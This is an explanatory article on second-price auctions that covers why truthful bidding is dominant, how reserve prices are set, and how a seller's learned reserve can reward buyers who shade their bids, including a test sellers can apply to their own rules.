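# Truthful bidding in second-price auctions, and how a seller who learns from bids can make it the only best response

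## The second-price auction and a seller who learns from bids

In a second-price auction, each buyer submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. If three buyers bid $10, $7 and $4, the first wins and pays $7. She would still have paid $7 if she had bid $8 or $800, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. A buyer in a single auction therefore gains nothing by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to her. But a seller who holds many such auctions can use bids from earlier ones to set minimum prices in later ones, and a buyer may then gain by bidding something else.

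William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* introduced the rule to economics in 1961. In an open auction, where buyers call out rising prices, the bidding stops at roughly the second-highest value, since by then only one interested buyer remains. In the usual sealed-bid sale, the winner pays her own bid, so every buyer must decide how far below her value to bid based on what she expects the others to do. Vickrey wanted a sealed-bid procedure that would match the open auction, and his solution was to charge the highest bidder the second-highest bid. He thought it a great advantage that a buyer no longer had to study the market and needed to know only what the item was worth to her.

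Several hundred stamp companies ran second-price auctions before Vickrey published. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the rule back to a mail sale that a Massachusetts firm, Wainwright & Lewis, announced in 1893. Four years later, the New York dealer William P. Brown explained to his customers that if the best offers for a lot were $2 and $10, the $10 bidder would get it for $2.10, one bidding step above the runner-up. Today the best-known use is in online advertising. Google's exchange for display advertisements began charging winners their own bids around 2019, but search advertising did not make this change, as the trade outlet PPC Land noted in August 2026. *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions* (Gans, 2026) discusses a lawsuit from the same month, in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon described its advertising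 auctions as second-price and charged many winners more than the rule allows.

### Utility and dominance

A buyer's value, v, is the most she would pay for the item, and only she knows it. Her utility is v − p if she wins and pays a price p, and zero if she loses. When the outcome is uncertain, she cares about her average utility, called her expected utility. Truthful bidding means bidding exactly v, and shading means bidding below it.

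The table gives the utility, in dollars, of a buyer whose value is $6 and who faces a single rival.

| Her bid | Rival bids $2 | Rival bids $5 | Rival bids $8 | Average, if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| $6 (truthful) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| $9 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1.00 |

Bidding $6 is weakly dominant, which means that it is never worse than another bid, whatever the rival does, and is sometimes better. It is better than bidding $3 when the rival bids $5, and better than bidding $9 when the rival bids $8, because a buyer who bids $9 then pays $8 for something worth $6 to her. Vickrey gave a short argument that the same holds for every value and every set of rival bids.

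*Domination* (2007), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, defines one strategy as strictly dominating another if it earns more against everything the other players might do. Weak dominance requires only that it earn at least as much against everything and more against something. The $6 bid is not strictly dominant, because all three bids earn $4 in the first column. If some feature of the auction took 50 cents off every payoff in the rows for $3 and $9, the truthful $6 bid would earn the most in all three columns and would be strictly dominant among these bids.

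A bid is the unique best response if it earns more than every other bid against what the rivals do, so whether one exists depends on their behaviour. If a rival always bids $2, the buyer has no unique best response, since any bid above $2 earns her the same $4. If the rival is equally likely to bid $2, $5 or $8, a bid of $6 earns more than $3 or $9 (last column), but $7 earns just as much as $6. If the rival's bid has some chance of falling in every part of the range from $0 to $10, the truthful bid of $6 is the unique best response. If the buyer bids anything else, the rival's bid will sometimes fall between her bid and $6, and she will then either lose an item she could have had at a profit or win one at a loss.

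Whether truthful bidding is the only best response or one of several hardly matters in a single auction, but it does matter in a series of auctions. A buyer who would earn the same today from a truthful bid and an untruthful one may choose the untruthful bid for a small advantage in a later round.

### Reserve prices and the two-buyer example

In a second-price auction, the seller's income depends on the second-highest bid. With one buyer and no minimum, the price is zero, however much she wants the item. Sellers therefore set a reserve price, a minimum below which they will not sell. A common reserve is the same for all buyers, while a personal reserve applies to one buyer only. The price to beat is the larger of the highest rival bid and the buyer's own reserve, and a buyer who wins pays it.

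To find the best reserve price, Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, starts with a single buyer. Let F(r) be the probability that her value is below r. A seller who asks r sells with probability 1 − F(r), so the expected revenue is r(1 − F(r)). The monopoly price is the r that maximizes this product. If the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution), the expected revenue is r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at r = 1/2.

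Suppose two buyers have independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and both bid truthfully. Without a reserve, the price is the lower of the two values. Both values exceed x with probability (1 − x)², and integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives an average price of 1/3. The higher value averages 2/3, so the winner gains 1/3 on average. Each buyer is equally likely to win, so each earns 1/6 a round on average.

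Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, work out what a common reserve R does to the seller's side of this. With probability R² both values lie below R and nobody buys. With probability 2R(1 − R) exactly one value clears the reserve, and that buyer pays R. With probability (1 − R)² both clear it, and the price is the lower of two values that both lie above R, which averages (1 + 2R)/3. Expected revenue is therefore

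2R²(1 − R) + (1 − R)²(1 + 2R)/3 = (1 + 3R² − 4R³)/3.

The slope of the seller's expected revenue with respect to the reserve price R is 2R − 4R², which is zero at R = 1/2. At that reserve, the seller earns an average of 5/12, which is 25% more than the 1/3 earned without a reserve.

A buyer with a value v above R must beat a price equal to R or her rival's value, whichever is higher. Averaged over the rival's possible values, her expected utility is (v² − R²)/2. A buyer with value 0.8 expects 0.32 without a reserve and 0.195 with a reserve of 1/2, and a buyer with value 0.4 drops from 0.08 to 0. Averaged over the buyer's own possible values as well, expected utility is (1 − 3R² + 2R³)/6, which is 1/6 when R = 0 and 1/12 when R = 1/2. The seller's best reserve, 1/2, therefore halves what the buyers earn. Together the two buyers lose 1/6 a round, and the seller collects half of that. The other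 half is lost because in the quarter of rounds where both values are below 1/2, the item goes unsold and the seller has no use for it.

A reserve near 1/2 earns almost as much as 1/2 itself. A reserve of 0.4, for example, brings in about 0.408, compared with 0.417 at 1/2. Setting the reserve too high loses more than setting it too low by the same amount, and any reserve above 3/4 earns less than no reserve at all.

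Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no selling procedure earns more on average than a second-price auction with the monopoly price as its reserve, provided that the buyers' values come independently from the same regular distribution. Regularity is a technical condition that the uniform, exponential and many other common distributions meet. The monopoly price does not depend on the number of buyers, but the reserve matters less as that number grows, since with many buyers at least two will usually clear it. Roughgarden adds that, under the same conditions, a seller does at least as well by attracting one more buyer as by setting the best reserve. In the uniform example, Vickrey's formula for the average second-highest of N values, (N − 1)/(N + 1), gives 1/2 for three buyers without a reserve, which is more than the 5/12 from two buyers with the best reserve.

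Still, sellers cannot always find extra buyers, and they have found reserves worthwhile. In 2008 Yahoo charged the same minimum of 10 cents for every search keyword. In an experiment that Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) describe in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, the company used Myerson's theory to raise these minimums. According to Roughgarden, the researchers used past bids to estimate the distribution of values for each of roughly half a million keywords, and for many of them calculated a best reserve of 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo cautiously raised its minimums only halfway to the calculated reserves, and its auction revenue rose by several per cent. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a more recent field experiment at a major publisher, which found a gain of 35% over a zero reserve.

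### The repeated auction

The calculation that led to 1/2 started from the distribution of the buyers' values, which a seller seldom knows. Sellers do have records of past bids, and Yahoo's researchers worked from such a record. Bellack (2016) later announced, in *Smarter optimizations to support a healthier programmatic market*, that Google's advertising exchange would use historical data to update minimum prices automatically. Trials on about 15% of transactions had raised the revenue of participating publishers by more than 5%.

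Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, model a seller who offers one new item to the same group of buyers in every round. Each buyer draws a new value for it from a distribution F, independently of the other buyers' values and her own earlier ones. The seller does not know F. Before the first round, the seller announces and commits to a learning rule, a formula that turns past bids into the next reserve. The buyers know the formula but do not see the current reserve before they bid. The rounds continue forever, and the seller and each buyer try to maximize their own average earnings per round.

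Because buyers draw new values each round, a buyer's bid today can teach the seller only about the shape of F, not about the value she will draw tomorrow. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's earlier *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2014; full version 2020) used a different model, in which each buyer drew one value and kept it for every round. A single truthful bid therefore revealed her value in all later rounds, and under standard assumptions the seller could do no better than to keep the reserve constant.

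A seller who commits to a formula is known to earn more than one who can change it at will. Commitment also lets a buyer work out in advance how her bids will affect later reserves. Because the horizon is infinite, no single round affects the average, so a buyer considering misreporting must compare bidding strategies over the long run, along with the reserves each one leads to.

Of the assumptions, the hidden reserve is the furthest from some actual practice. Google said in 2016 that it sent buyers its minimum prices with the bid request. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that an exchange may apply a higher minimum than the one it sends.

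In the uniform example, a simple learning rule would keep the bids of the last W rounds and choose the common reserve that would have earned the most on them. If both buyers always bid truthfully, this reserve approaches 1/2 as W grows. In the limit, the seller earns an average of 5/12 a round and each buyer 1/12, as if the seller had known the distribution from the start.

Those figures assume truthful bids, but buyers may no longer bid truthfully. A bid now affects both whether the buyer wins the current item and the reserves the seller later computes from past bids. Vickrey's argument covers only the first effect. The second can be quite direct, with higher bids raising a buyer's own later reserve. *With RPO, Advertisers Who Bid Higher Paid Pay Higher Prices Over Time*, a trial exhibit from the Justice Department's case against Google, illustrates this under reserve price optimisation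 (RPO). It compares two advertisers for whom the publisher has set the same minimum of $1. The one whose past bids average $3 faces a reserve of $2, and the one whose past bids average $2 faces a reserve of $1.50.

Truthful bidding remains a best response in the repeated auction if a buyer whose rivals bid truthfully cannot raise her long-run average payoff by bidding any other way. Can a buyer who knows the learning rule get more than her 1/12 a round by bidding something other than her value?

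## Proving that truthful bidding is dominant in a single auction

A buyer who misreports in a repeated auction accepts a worse result in the current round in the hope of a larger gain later. We can see how much worse by analyzing one round on its own.

Once a buyer's rivals have sealed their bids and the seller has chosen a reserve, the price she has to beat, p, is fixed, although she may not know it. She wins and pays p if her bid b is above p, and she loses and pays nothing if b is below p. Her bid therefore determines whether she buys at p but does not affect p itself. Buying at p is worth v − p to her, so she wants to buy when p is below v and to stay out when p is above v. Bidding v achieves this for every p.

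The table gives the utility, in dollars, of a buyer whose value is $10.

| Price to beat | She bids $8 | She bids $10 (truthful) | She bids $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | wins, 3 | wins, 3 | wins, 3 |
| $9 | loses, 0 | wins, 1 | wins, 1 |
| $12 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 | wins, −2 |

Bidding $8 instead of $10 changes her result only if the price to beat lies between $8 and $10. If it is $9, she loses an item she could have bought for $1 less than it is worth to her. If it is $7, she wins and pays $7, as she would have with a truthful bid, and if it is $12, she loses either way. Bidding $13 changes her result only if the price to beat lies between $10 and $13. If it is $12, she wins and pays $2 more than the item is worth to her.

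*Bidding in Second-Price Auctions*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, divides the proof into two cases, depending on whether an honest bid would win. If it would, a higher bid changes nothing, and a lower one either changes nothing or loses a profitable purchase. If it would not, a lower bid changes nothing, and a higher one either changes nothing or buys the item for more than it is worth to the bidder. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) proves the general theorem using the same two cases, without assuming anything about how the buyers' values are distributed.

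Weak dominance also requires that, for every bid b other than v, the truthful bid earns strictly more at some price. Any price strictly between b and v meets this requirement. Ties with the highest rival don't change the result. A truthful buyer who ties has p = v and earns zero whether she wins or loses, while an underbidder who ties may lose the auction and miss a profit.

A price that is independent of the winner's own bid does not by itself make truthful bidding dominant. Vickrey asked whether charging the third-highest bid might work better, and concluded that buyers would then bid above their values. Suppose the rivals bid $12 and $7. A buyer with a value of $10 who bids $13 wins and pays $7, for a gain of $3, whereas a truthful bid loses. She can profit by outbidding a rival whose bid exceeds her value because she pays less than the bid she had to beat. In the second-price auction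 she would pay that rival's bid and lose money.

### The cost of misreporting

Subtracting each misreport's utility from the truthful one in the table gives the cost of misreporting. Bidding $8 costs $1 if the price to beat is $9, and bidding $13 costs $2 if it is $12. In general,

cost = |v − p| if p lies between b and v, and 0 otherwise.

A buyer does not know p when she bids, so she has to average over it. Let G(p) be the probability that the price to beat is at most p, and let g(p) be its density. The expected cost of bidding b when the value is v is

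C(b, v) = ∫_b^v (v − p) g(p) dp.

For an overbid, the integral runs from the higher number to the lower one and v − p is negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the cost is again positive or zero. If p takes some value with positive probability, as it does when there is a known reserve, that value adds its probability times |v − p| to the cost.

Integrating by parts turns the same cost into ∫_b^v (G(s) − G(b)) ds. Since G(s) is the chance of winning with a bid of s, the integral adds up, over every s between b and v, the chance of winning lost by bidding b instead of s. Escudé and Sinander (2020), in *Strictly strategy-proof auctions*, generalize this formula to every selling procedure in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

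With one truthful rival whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, and no reserve, g(p) = 1, and bidding b instead of v costs the buyer (v − b)²/2 in expectation. A buyer with value 0.8 expects to earn 0.32 from a truthful bid. Bidding 0.7 costs her 0.005, bidding 0.6 costs 0.02, and bidding 0 costs all 0.32. The cost grows with the square of the misreport, because a misreport half as large is half as likely to matter and loses half as much on average when it does. Small misreports therefore cost very little, so a small gain in later rounds under a learning rule is enough to make one worthwhile.

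A common reserve of 1/2 changes these figures only for bids below 1/2. Any such bid now costs the buyer 0.195, the entire expected profit from bidding truthfully.

With more rivals, the cost of misbidding depends heavily on the buyer's own value. Lusk, Alexander and Rousu (2004) calculated it in *Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research*, a book for researchers who use auctions to learn what shoppers would pay for a new product. In one simulation, ten buyers have values uniform between $0 and $10, and one of them bids $2 over her value. On average this costs her practically nothing if her value is $2, about 5 cents if it is $5 and $1.11 if it is $8. These numbers match the formula, by which a buyer with value v who bids b against nine truthful rivals earns (v − 0.9b)(b/10)⁹ on average. If her value is $5, she gains 0.1 cent by bidding $5 and loses 5.2 cents by bidding $7.

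Underbidding by $2 costs much less in this example, about a tenth of a cent at a value of $5 and 8 cents at a value of $8. A buyer with a middling value will almost certainly lose to one of her nine rivals anyway, so she gives up very little by bidding low. If she overbids, she wins mostly when a rival has pushed the price above her value. But when Lusk and colleagues assumed that the rivals' values clustered at the low end or around the middle, underbidding was the more expensive mistake for a buyer with a value of $8, who could then expect to win with a truthful bid.

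They compared the auction with a sale in which the buyer bids against a random price and pays that price if her bid is higher. For the buyer, this sale is the same as a second-price auction against one rival whose bid has the same distribution as the price. If the price is uniform between $0 and $10, a $2 misreport costs her 20 cents on average at each of the three values they considered. Misreporting costs little in large auctions, which may help explain why people in experiments do not always bid their values.

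### Reserves, and what a buyer needs to know

The argument holds for any p that does not depend on the buyer's own current bid. So p may be a rival's bid or a reserve. The reserve may be public or hidden, fixed or random, the same for all buyers or personal, and the seller may compute it from the rivals' current bids or from anyone's past bids.

Suppose the highest rival bid is $7 and the seller tosses a coin to choose between no reserve and a reserve of $9. The price to beat is $7 or $9 with equal probability. Our buyer with a value of $10 earns $3 or $1 from a truthful bid, an average of $2. Bidding $8 earns her $3 or nothing, an average of $1.50. A truthful bid does at least as well as any other at each possible price, so it also does at least as well on average, whatever the probabilities.

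For the same reason, her attitude to risk makes no difference to how she should bid, though it does in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) recall the classic result that risk-averse buyers bid higher in those auctions because they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning.

In a first-price auction, as Nedelec and colleagues show, a buyer's best bid b solves b + G(b)/g(b) = v, where G is now the distribution of the highest rival bid. Against one rival whose bids are uniform between 0 and 1, her best bid is v/2, but it could differ against another rival. In a second-price auction, her best bid is v whatever G is, even if her rivals are careless or badly informed.

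Truthful bidding does not guarantee the bidder any particular profit. A seller who knew that her value was $10 could set a personal reserve of $9.99 and leave her at most one cent. Truthful bidding would still be weakly dominant in that round, since her bid could not change the reserve. If the seller had learned her value from her earlier bids, she would have reason to regret those bids, but the proof covers a single round and does not account for how a bid affects later ones.

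### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that the price does not depend on the buyer's own bid. In a first-price auction the winner pays her bid, so a buyer with a value of $10 must bid less than $10 to make a profit. With n buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, each bids (n − 1)/n of her value in equilibrium, which is half for two buyers and nine tenths for ten.

The proof also assumes that the bidder knows what the item is worth to her. Three companies bidding for an oil field might estimate its worth at $10 million, $9 million and $2 million, when it is actually worth the average, $7 million. If each bids its own estimate, the winner pays $9 million for a $7 million field. Each company would do better to take into account that if it wins, its rivals' estimates were probably lower. An equilibrium may not even exist when buyers have private information both about their own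 taste for the item and about a quality that matters to all of them, as *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* (Jackson, 2005) shows with an example.

A binding budget links one auction to the next even if the seller learns nothing. Suppose a buyer has $10 to spend in two auctions, each for an item worth $10 to her, and the prices to beat are $8 and then $3. If she bids truthfully, she wins the first for a gain of $2 and cannot afford the second. If she bids $7 in the first auction, she loses it but wins the second for a gain of $7. Buyers are regularly in this position in *real-time bidding*, the automatic sale of advertising space one view at a time. *RTB Formulation Using Point Process* (2023) derives the best bid under a limit on expected spending and finds that it depends on the competition even in second-price auctions.

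Collusion breaks the assumption that the rivals' bids are fixed, and Vickrey explicitly excluded it. Take two buyers with values of $10 and $9. If both bid truthfully, the first gains $1 and the second gains nothing. If the first instead pays the second $4 to bid zero, and there is no reserve, the first pays the seller nothing and gains $6. The second has no reason to break the deal by bidding $9, since she would still lose to the bid of $10. *Bidder collusion* reports a common belief, which had lacked rigorous support, that second-price auctions are more open to collusion than first-price ones. The example shows one reason for this belief, because in a first-price auction the first buyer would have to bid low to profit from the deal, and the second could then cheat by bidding slightly more.

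Finally, the seller must not add a bid after seeing the others. If our buyer bids $10 and her only rival bids $7, a dishonest seller can slip in a false bid of $9.99 and collect nearly all of her value. Porter and Shoham (2004), in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, work out how buyers respond if they know that the seller will do this with probability P, charging the winner her own bid. With N buyers and uniform values, each bids

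b = v(N − 1)/(N − 1 + P).

At P = 0 this is truthful bidding, and at P = 1 it is the first-price bid. With two buyers and a 50% chance that the seller cheats, each buyer bids two thirds of her value. An honest seller whom buyers suspect this much therefore loses a third of the revenue with two buyers, but only about 5% with ten. Vickrey had already foreseen that a seller might use a false bid. He proposed that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before passing them to the seller together, and that the winner see the second-highest bid.

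### Ties and other equilibria

Because truthful bidding is weakly dominant, a buyer can never gain by misreporting, but a misreport may cost nothing. The cost formula gives zero whenever p has no chance of falling between b and v. If every buyer's misreport costs nothing given what the others do, all of them can misreport in equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of bidding strategies in which no buyer can gain by changing only her own. Escudé and Sinander note that a second-price auction has many besides the truthful one. In their example, one buyer always bids more than anyone's possible value and all the others bid zero. If values lie between $0 and $10, for example, she could bid $11. She wins every time and pays nothing, so she cannot do better. To win, a rival would have to pay $11 for something worth at most $10 to her, so no rival can do better than bidding zero. The seller earns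 nothing, and the same buyer gets the item however little she wants it.

Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, found every equilibrium for three or more buyers with independent values, each known only to the buyer who holds it. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, extended the result to several identical items and explained the reasoning in detail. For a single item, apart from the extreme case just described, each equilibrium has a threshold t. Buyers with values above t bid truthfully. A buyer whose value is below t bids zero, except for one particular buyer, the "high bidder", who bids t. If t is zero, everyone bids truthfully.

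Suppose t is $4, the high bidder's value is $1, and her rivals' values are $3 and $2. She bids $4, they bid zero, and she gets the item for free although both rivals value it more. Neither rival can gain by bidding differently, because a rival would have to pay $4 to win. The high bidder takes no risk as long as the others keep to their strategies, since her $4 bid wins only when they have all bid zero.

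The seller's loss from such an equilibrium depends on the threshold. With three buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, truthful bidding brings in 1/2 on average.

- With probability t³ all three values are below t, and the price falls from an average of t/2 to zero.
- With probability t²(1 − t) only the high bidder's value is above t, and the price falls from an average of 2t/3 to zero.
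- With probability 2t²(1 − t) the only value above t belongs to another buyer, and the price rises from an average of 2t/3 to t.

In all other cases the price is the same as under truthful bidding. The last two changes cancel, and the seller's average revenue is (1 − t⁴)/2. A threshold of 1/2 lowers revenue by about 6%, from 0.5 to 0.469, and a threshold of 0.9 lowers it by about 66%.

With three or more buyers there are no further equilibria, because truthful bidding spreads from one buyer to the next. If one buyer sometimes bids just above some level c, her bids can set the price for the other buyers. Misreporting values near c would then lower their expected payoff, so they bid truthfully there. Their truthful bids can in turn set the price for everyone else. Blume and colleagues show that this process continues until all buyers bid truthfully whenever their values exceed c.

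With only two buyers, misreporting can be harmless. Suppose both bid truthfully except when their values lie between $3 and $6, where one always bids $6 and the other always bids $3. Neither ever faces a price between $3 and $6, so neither loses anything by misreporting. A third buyer would want to bid in that range, and the first two would then lose by misreporting.

Nedelec and colleagues call the untruthful equilibria pathological and set them aside, as most authors do, with good reason. The high bidder sometimes bids more than her value, and she would lose money if a rival unexpectedly bid between her value and her bid. The buyers who bid zero would regret it whenever she did not turn up. But as long as everyone follows the equilibrium, nobody regrets her bid even after learning all the others' values, whatever the distribution of values. A few large buyers who meet in auction after auction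 would also have more opportunity than strangers to settle who takes which role.

A reserve is more practical. Blume and Heidhues prove that with three or more buyers, any effective reserve leaves only one equilibrium, in which every buyer whose value exceeds the reserve bids truthfully. With a reserve of $2, the buyer who always bid $11 would sometimes pay $2 for an item worth $1 to her, so she stops bidding above the reserve when her value is below it. There is then some chance that nobody else meets the reserve, so every buyer with a value above $2 wants to bid at least $2. Their bids become possible prices, and truthful bidding spreads upwards as before. With two buyers, a reserve may not be enough. In the example with the gap, a reserve of $2 changes nothing between $3 and $6, so the gap can remain.

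Truthful bidding is also not the only best response when a buyer's value is at or below the reserve. With a $2 reserve, a buyer whose value is $1 loses with any bid below $2, and Blume and colleagues treat all such bids as zero. This does no harm in a single auction, but a learning rule may use her losing bid to set the next reserve.

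## Checking whether a learned reserve price rewards low bids

A buyer who knows the learning rule can get more than 1/12 a round, even if her rival keeps bidding truthfully. She bids low only when her value is in a limited range, where doing so costs her little and lowers the reserve.

### The histogram example

In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh analyse the simple rule from the two-buyer example, which they call the histogram method. The seller sets the common reserve that would have earned the most on the bids of the last W rounds, choosing the lower one if two reserves tie. W is so large that sampling noise has no effect.

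Two buyers have values uniform between 0 and 1. One bids truthfully, and the other does too unless her value lies between 0.379 and 2/3, in which case she bids 0.379. Only the truthful buyer bids inside that range, so the seller's records contain few such bids. Above 0.379, revenue on the recorded bids peaks at 0.383, with a reserve of 2/3. A reserve of exactly 0.379 also earns 0.383, because all the bids lowered to 0.379 still meet it. The seller is indifferent between the two reserves and takes the lower one.

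| Average per round | Both truthful, reserve 0.5 | One buyer shades, reserve 0.379 | Both truthful, no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who shades | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.167 |
| Truthful rival | 0.083 | 0.135 | 0.167 |
| Seller | 0.417 | 0.383 | 0.333 |

The shading buyer earns about 31% more than before, and the seller loses about 40% of the revenue the reserve had added. If the reserve had dropped to 0.379 without her shading, she would have earned 0.113. Shading costs her 0.004 of that, in rounds where the rival's bid falls between 0.379 and her value. The rival bears none of this cost and gains twice as much from the lower reserve, so with a common reserve each buyer would prefer that someone else did the shading, although it is still profitable to do it alone.

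The strategy fails if the low bid is even slightly too low. The paper gives this bid as 0.378 in its main text and 0.379 in its appendix. At 0.378, the seller would earn slightly more from a reserve of 2/3 and would switch to it, reducing the buyer's average earnings to 0.043, about half of what truthful bidding earns. A cautious buyer would bid slightly more, since a low bid of 0.40 over the same range still earns her 0.105.

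A seller may instead pool all the bids and set the monopoly price of the pooled distribution. This method ignores who bid against whom and is easier to exploit. A buyer who bids 1/3 whenever her value lies between 1/3 and 2/3 lowers the reserve to 1/3. She then earns 0.117 a round, and the seller's revenue falls to 0.364.

The histogram method fails with a single buyer. Suppose she bids 0.01 whenever her value is above 0.01. No recorded bid exceeds 0.01, so any higher reserve would have earned nothing, and the seller sets the reserve at 0.01. She buys in 99% of rounds and earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.125 under truthful bidding and a reserve of 1/2. The seller's revenue falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 a round.

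Sellers have known about the problem for some time. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh note that Ostrovsky and Schwarz, in their work for Yahoo, dropped the highest bid from each auction before estimating the distribution of values, but did not formally discuss the consequences. Losing bids still count under that rule, and a buyer with two or three rivals loses often. Other sellers lump many kinds of item together so that no one buyer's bids weigh much, but the resulting reserve fits none of the items well.

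### Why a little shading pays

The incentive to bid low does not depend on the uniform distribution, though the exact numbers do. Suppose a buyer never bids more than a small amount ε below her value. The loss from misreporting grows with the square of the misreport, so she loses an amount of order ε² per round. If her shading lowers the reserve by an amount proportional to ε, she saves that amount in each round where the reserve sets her price, and the probability of such a round does not shrink with ε. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to ε, which exceeds the loss when ε is small enough.

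Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's Proposition 1 makes this precise for a group of n buyers, of whom all but one bid truthfully. Let f_max be the highest density of the value distribution. The proposition requires that:

- the rule stays the same over time, and with a long window the reserve settles at a fixed level;
- by shading no bid by more than ε, the buyer lowers that level by at least Cε, for some C between 0 and 1;
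- in at least a share q of rounds, one buyer's value is far enough above the old reserve that her bid would clear the new one even after shading by ε, and all the other values are below the new reserve;
- ε is smaller than qC/(n·f_max).

Each buyer is equally likely to be the one with the high value, so the shading buyer saves Cε with probability at least q/n. Her loss in the current round averages at most f_max·ε²/2. Her net gain per round is then at least

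qCε/n − f_max·ε²/2,

and the last condition ensures that this is no less than half of the first term.

Suppose again that the seller uses the histogram method, and that the buyer now bids 0.484 whenever her value lies between 0.484 and 0.526. This lowers the reserve from 0.5 to 0.484. By the proposition, she gains at least 0.0009 a round, or 1.1%. This bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives a gain of 0.0040, or 4.8%.

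Kanoria and Nazerzadeh also overstate the seller's loss in this case, putting it at no less than 0.0037 a round, or 0.9%. Their bound counts the rounds in which a buyer who would have bought anyway pays less, but it omits the extra sales from a lower reserve. With both included, revenue falls only from 0.4167 to 0.4160. The revenue curve is almost flat near the best reserve, so the seller loses on the order of ε² while the buyer gains on the order of ε. A seller who watches only revenue will hardly notice shading on this scale. The loss becomes noticeable only with a larger distortion, like the one that brought the reserve to 0.379.

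Most reasonable rules meet the second condition, although it looks the most demanding of the four. If every buyer cut all her bids by 1%, the learned reserve should also fall by 1%, since changing the currency should not change the outcome. If the reserve also responds smoothly to the bids, the effects of the individual buyers must add up to that 1%, so two similar buyers would each account for half of it. The condition fails if a buyer's bids have no effect on the reserve she faces, and the next section repairs the rule by removing that effect.

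The third condition holds much less often as the number of buyers grows. The reserve of 1/2 sets a given buyer's price only when her value is above 1/2 and all her rivals' values are below it. This happens in one round out of 4 with two buyers, and in one out of 1,024 with ten. Learning a common reserve therefore creates the strongest incentive to shade bids when there are few buyers, which is also when the reserve is worth the most to the seller.

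### Running the check before the auction

The inequality gives the seller a test that needs only a file of past bids and the proposed rule. The bids should come from auctions in which they could not affect later reserves, so that the seller has some reason to treat them as values. Then:

1. Multiply one buyer's bids by 0.95 or 0.9, leave everyone else's alone, and recompute the reserve.
2. Multiply the fall in the reserve by the share of rounds in which the reserve would set her price.
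3. Subtract the cost of misreporting, averaged over her recorded values, with the new reserve included in the price to beat.

If the result is positive, the rule rewards low bids.

For two buyers with uniformly distributed values and the pooled rule, the calculation has a closed form. If one buyer bids a fraction a of her value, the learned reserve is a/(1 + a), and the rest follows from the formulas in the previous two sections. The table gives her results per 1,000 rounds, compared with the 83.3 she would earn by bidding truthfully.

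| Cut in her bids | Learned reserve | Gain from lower reserve | Cost of shading | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.497 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.487 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.474 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.444 | 13.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.375 | 30.6 | 34.5 | −3.9 |

The pooled rule fails the test at every small cut in the table. A seller should not rely on large cuts, because one who tried only a 40% cut would wrongly conclude that shading is unprofitable.

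A positive result proves that the rule has a problem, but the test can miss one, because the buyer may have better strategies than the ones the seller tried. For example, cutting all her bids by the same proportion raises this buyer's earnings by at most 6%, while flattening her bids between 1/3 and 2/3 raises them by 41%. The seller should also try flattened ranges on either side of the current reserve.

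Subtracting a fixed amount from each bid can be a misleading test of whether a learned reserve rewards low bids. According to *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, higher bids lead to a lower reserve under some distributions. Suppose a single buyer bids $2 in 60% of rounds and $4 in the rest. A reserve of $2 earns $2 a round and a reserve of $4 earns $1.60, so the seller sets $2. If every bid drops by $1, a reserve of $1 earns $1 a round and a reserve of $3 earns $1.20, so the seller raises the reserve to $3 and might conclude that shading hurts the buyer. If every bid were halved instead, the reserve would fall to $1.

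The seller's records may be missing low bids. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) studies data in which buyers whose values are below the reserve do not bid. If the old reserve was 0.5, the seller has no bids below 0.5 and cannot calculate what a reserve of 0.45 would have earned. The check therefore requires some rounds with a low reserve or no reserve.

When a reserve rule is too complicated to analyze with formulas, a researcher can simulate the auction. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposes a measure of the incentive to misreport that can be computed by running the auction as a black box, for one round or a series. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) uses a measure of this kind to weigh the revenue from different reserve rules against how much they encourage bidders to shade their bids.

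### What a well-prepared buyer would do

Researchers at Criteo, which buys advertising space for its clients, studied the problem from the buyer's side in *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018). In their model, the seller sets each buyer a personal reserve equal to the monopoly price computed from her past bids. Only the highest bidder can win, and if she bids below her reserve, the item goes unsold.

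One strategy for a buyer with uniform values is to bid truthfully when her value v is above 1/2 and to bid 0.25/(1 − v) when it is below. For any v below 1/2, a reserve equal to her bid sells with probability 1 − v, so it earns 0.25/(1 − v) × (1 − v) = 0.25. Every reserve from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore earns the seller the same amount, and the seller chooses the lowest. If the seller would choose a different one, the buyer can bid slightly more at low values to make the lowest reserve the most profitable.

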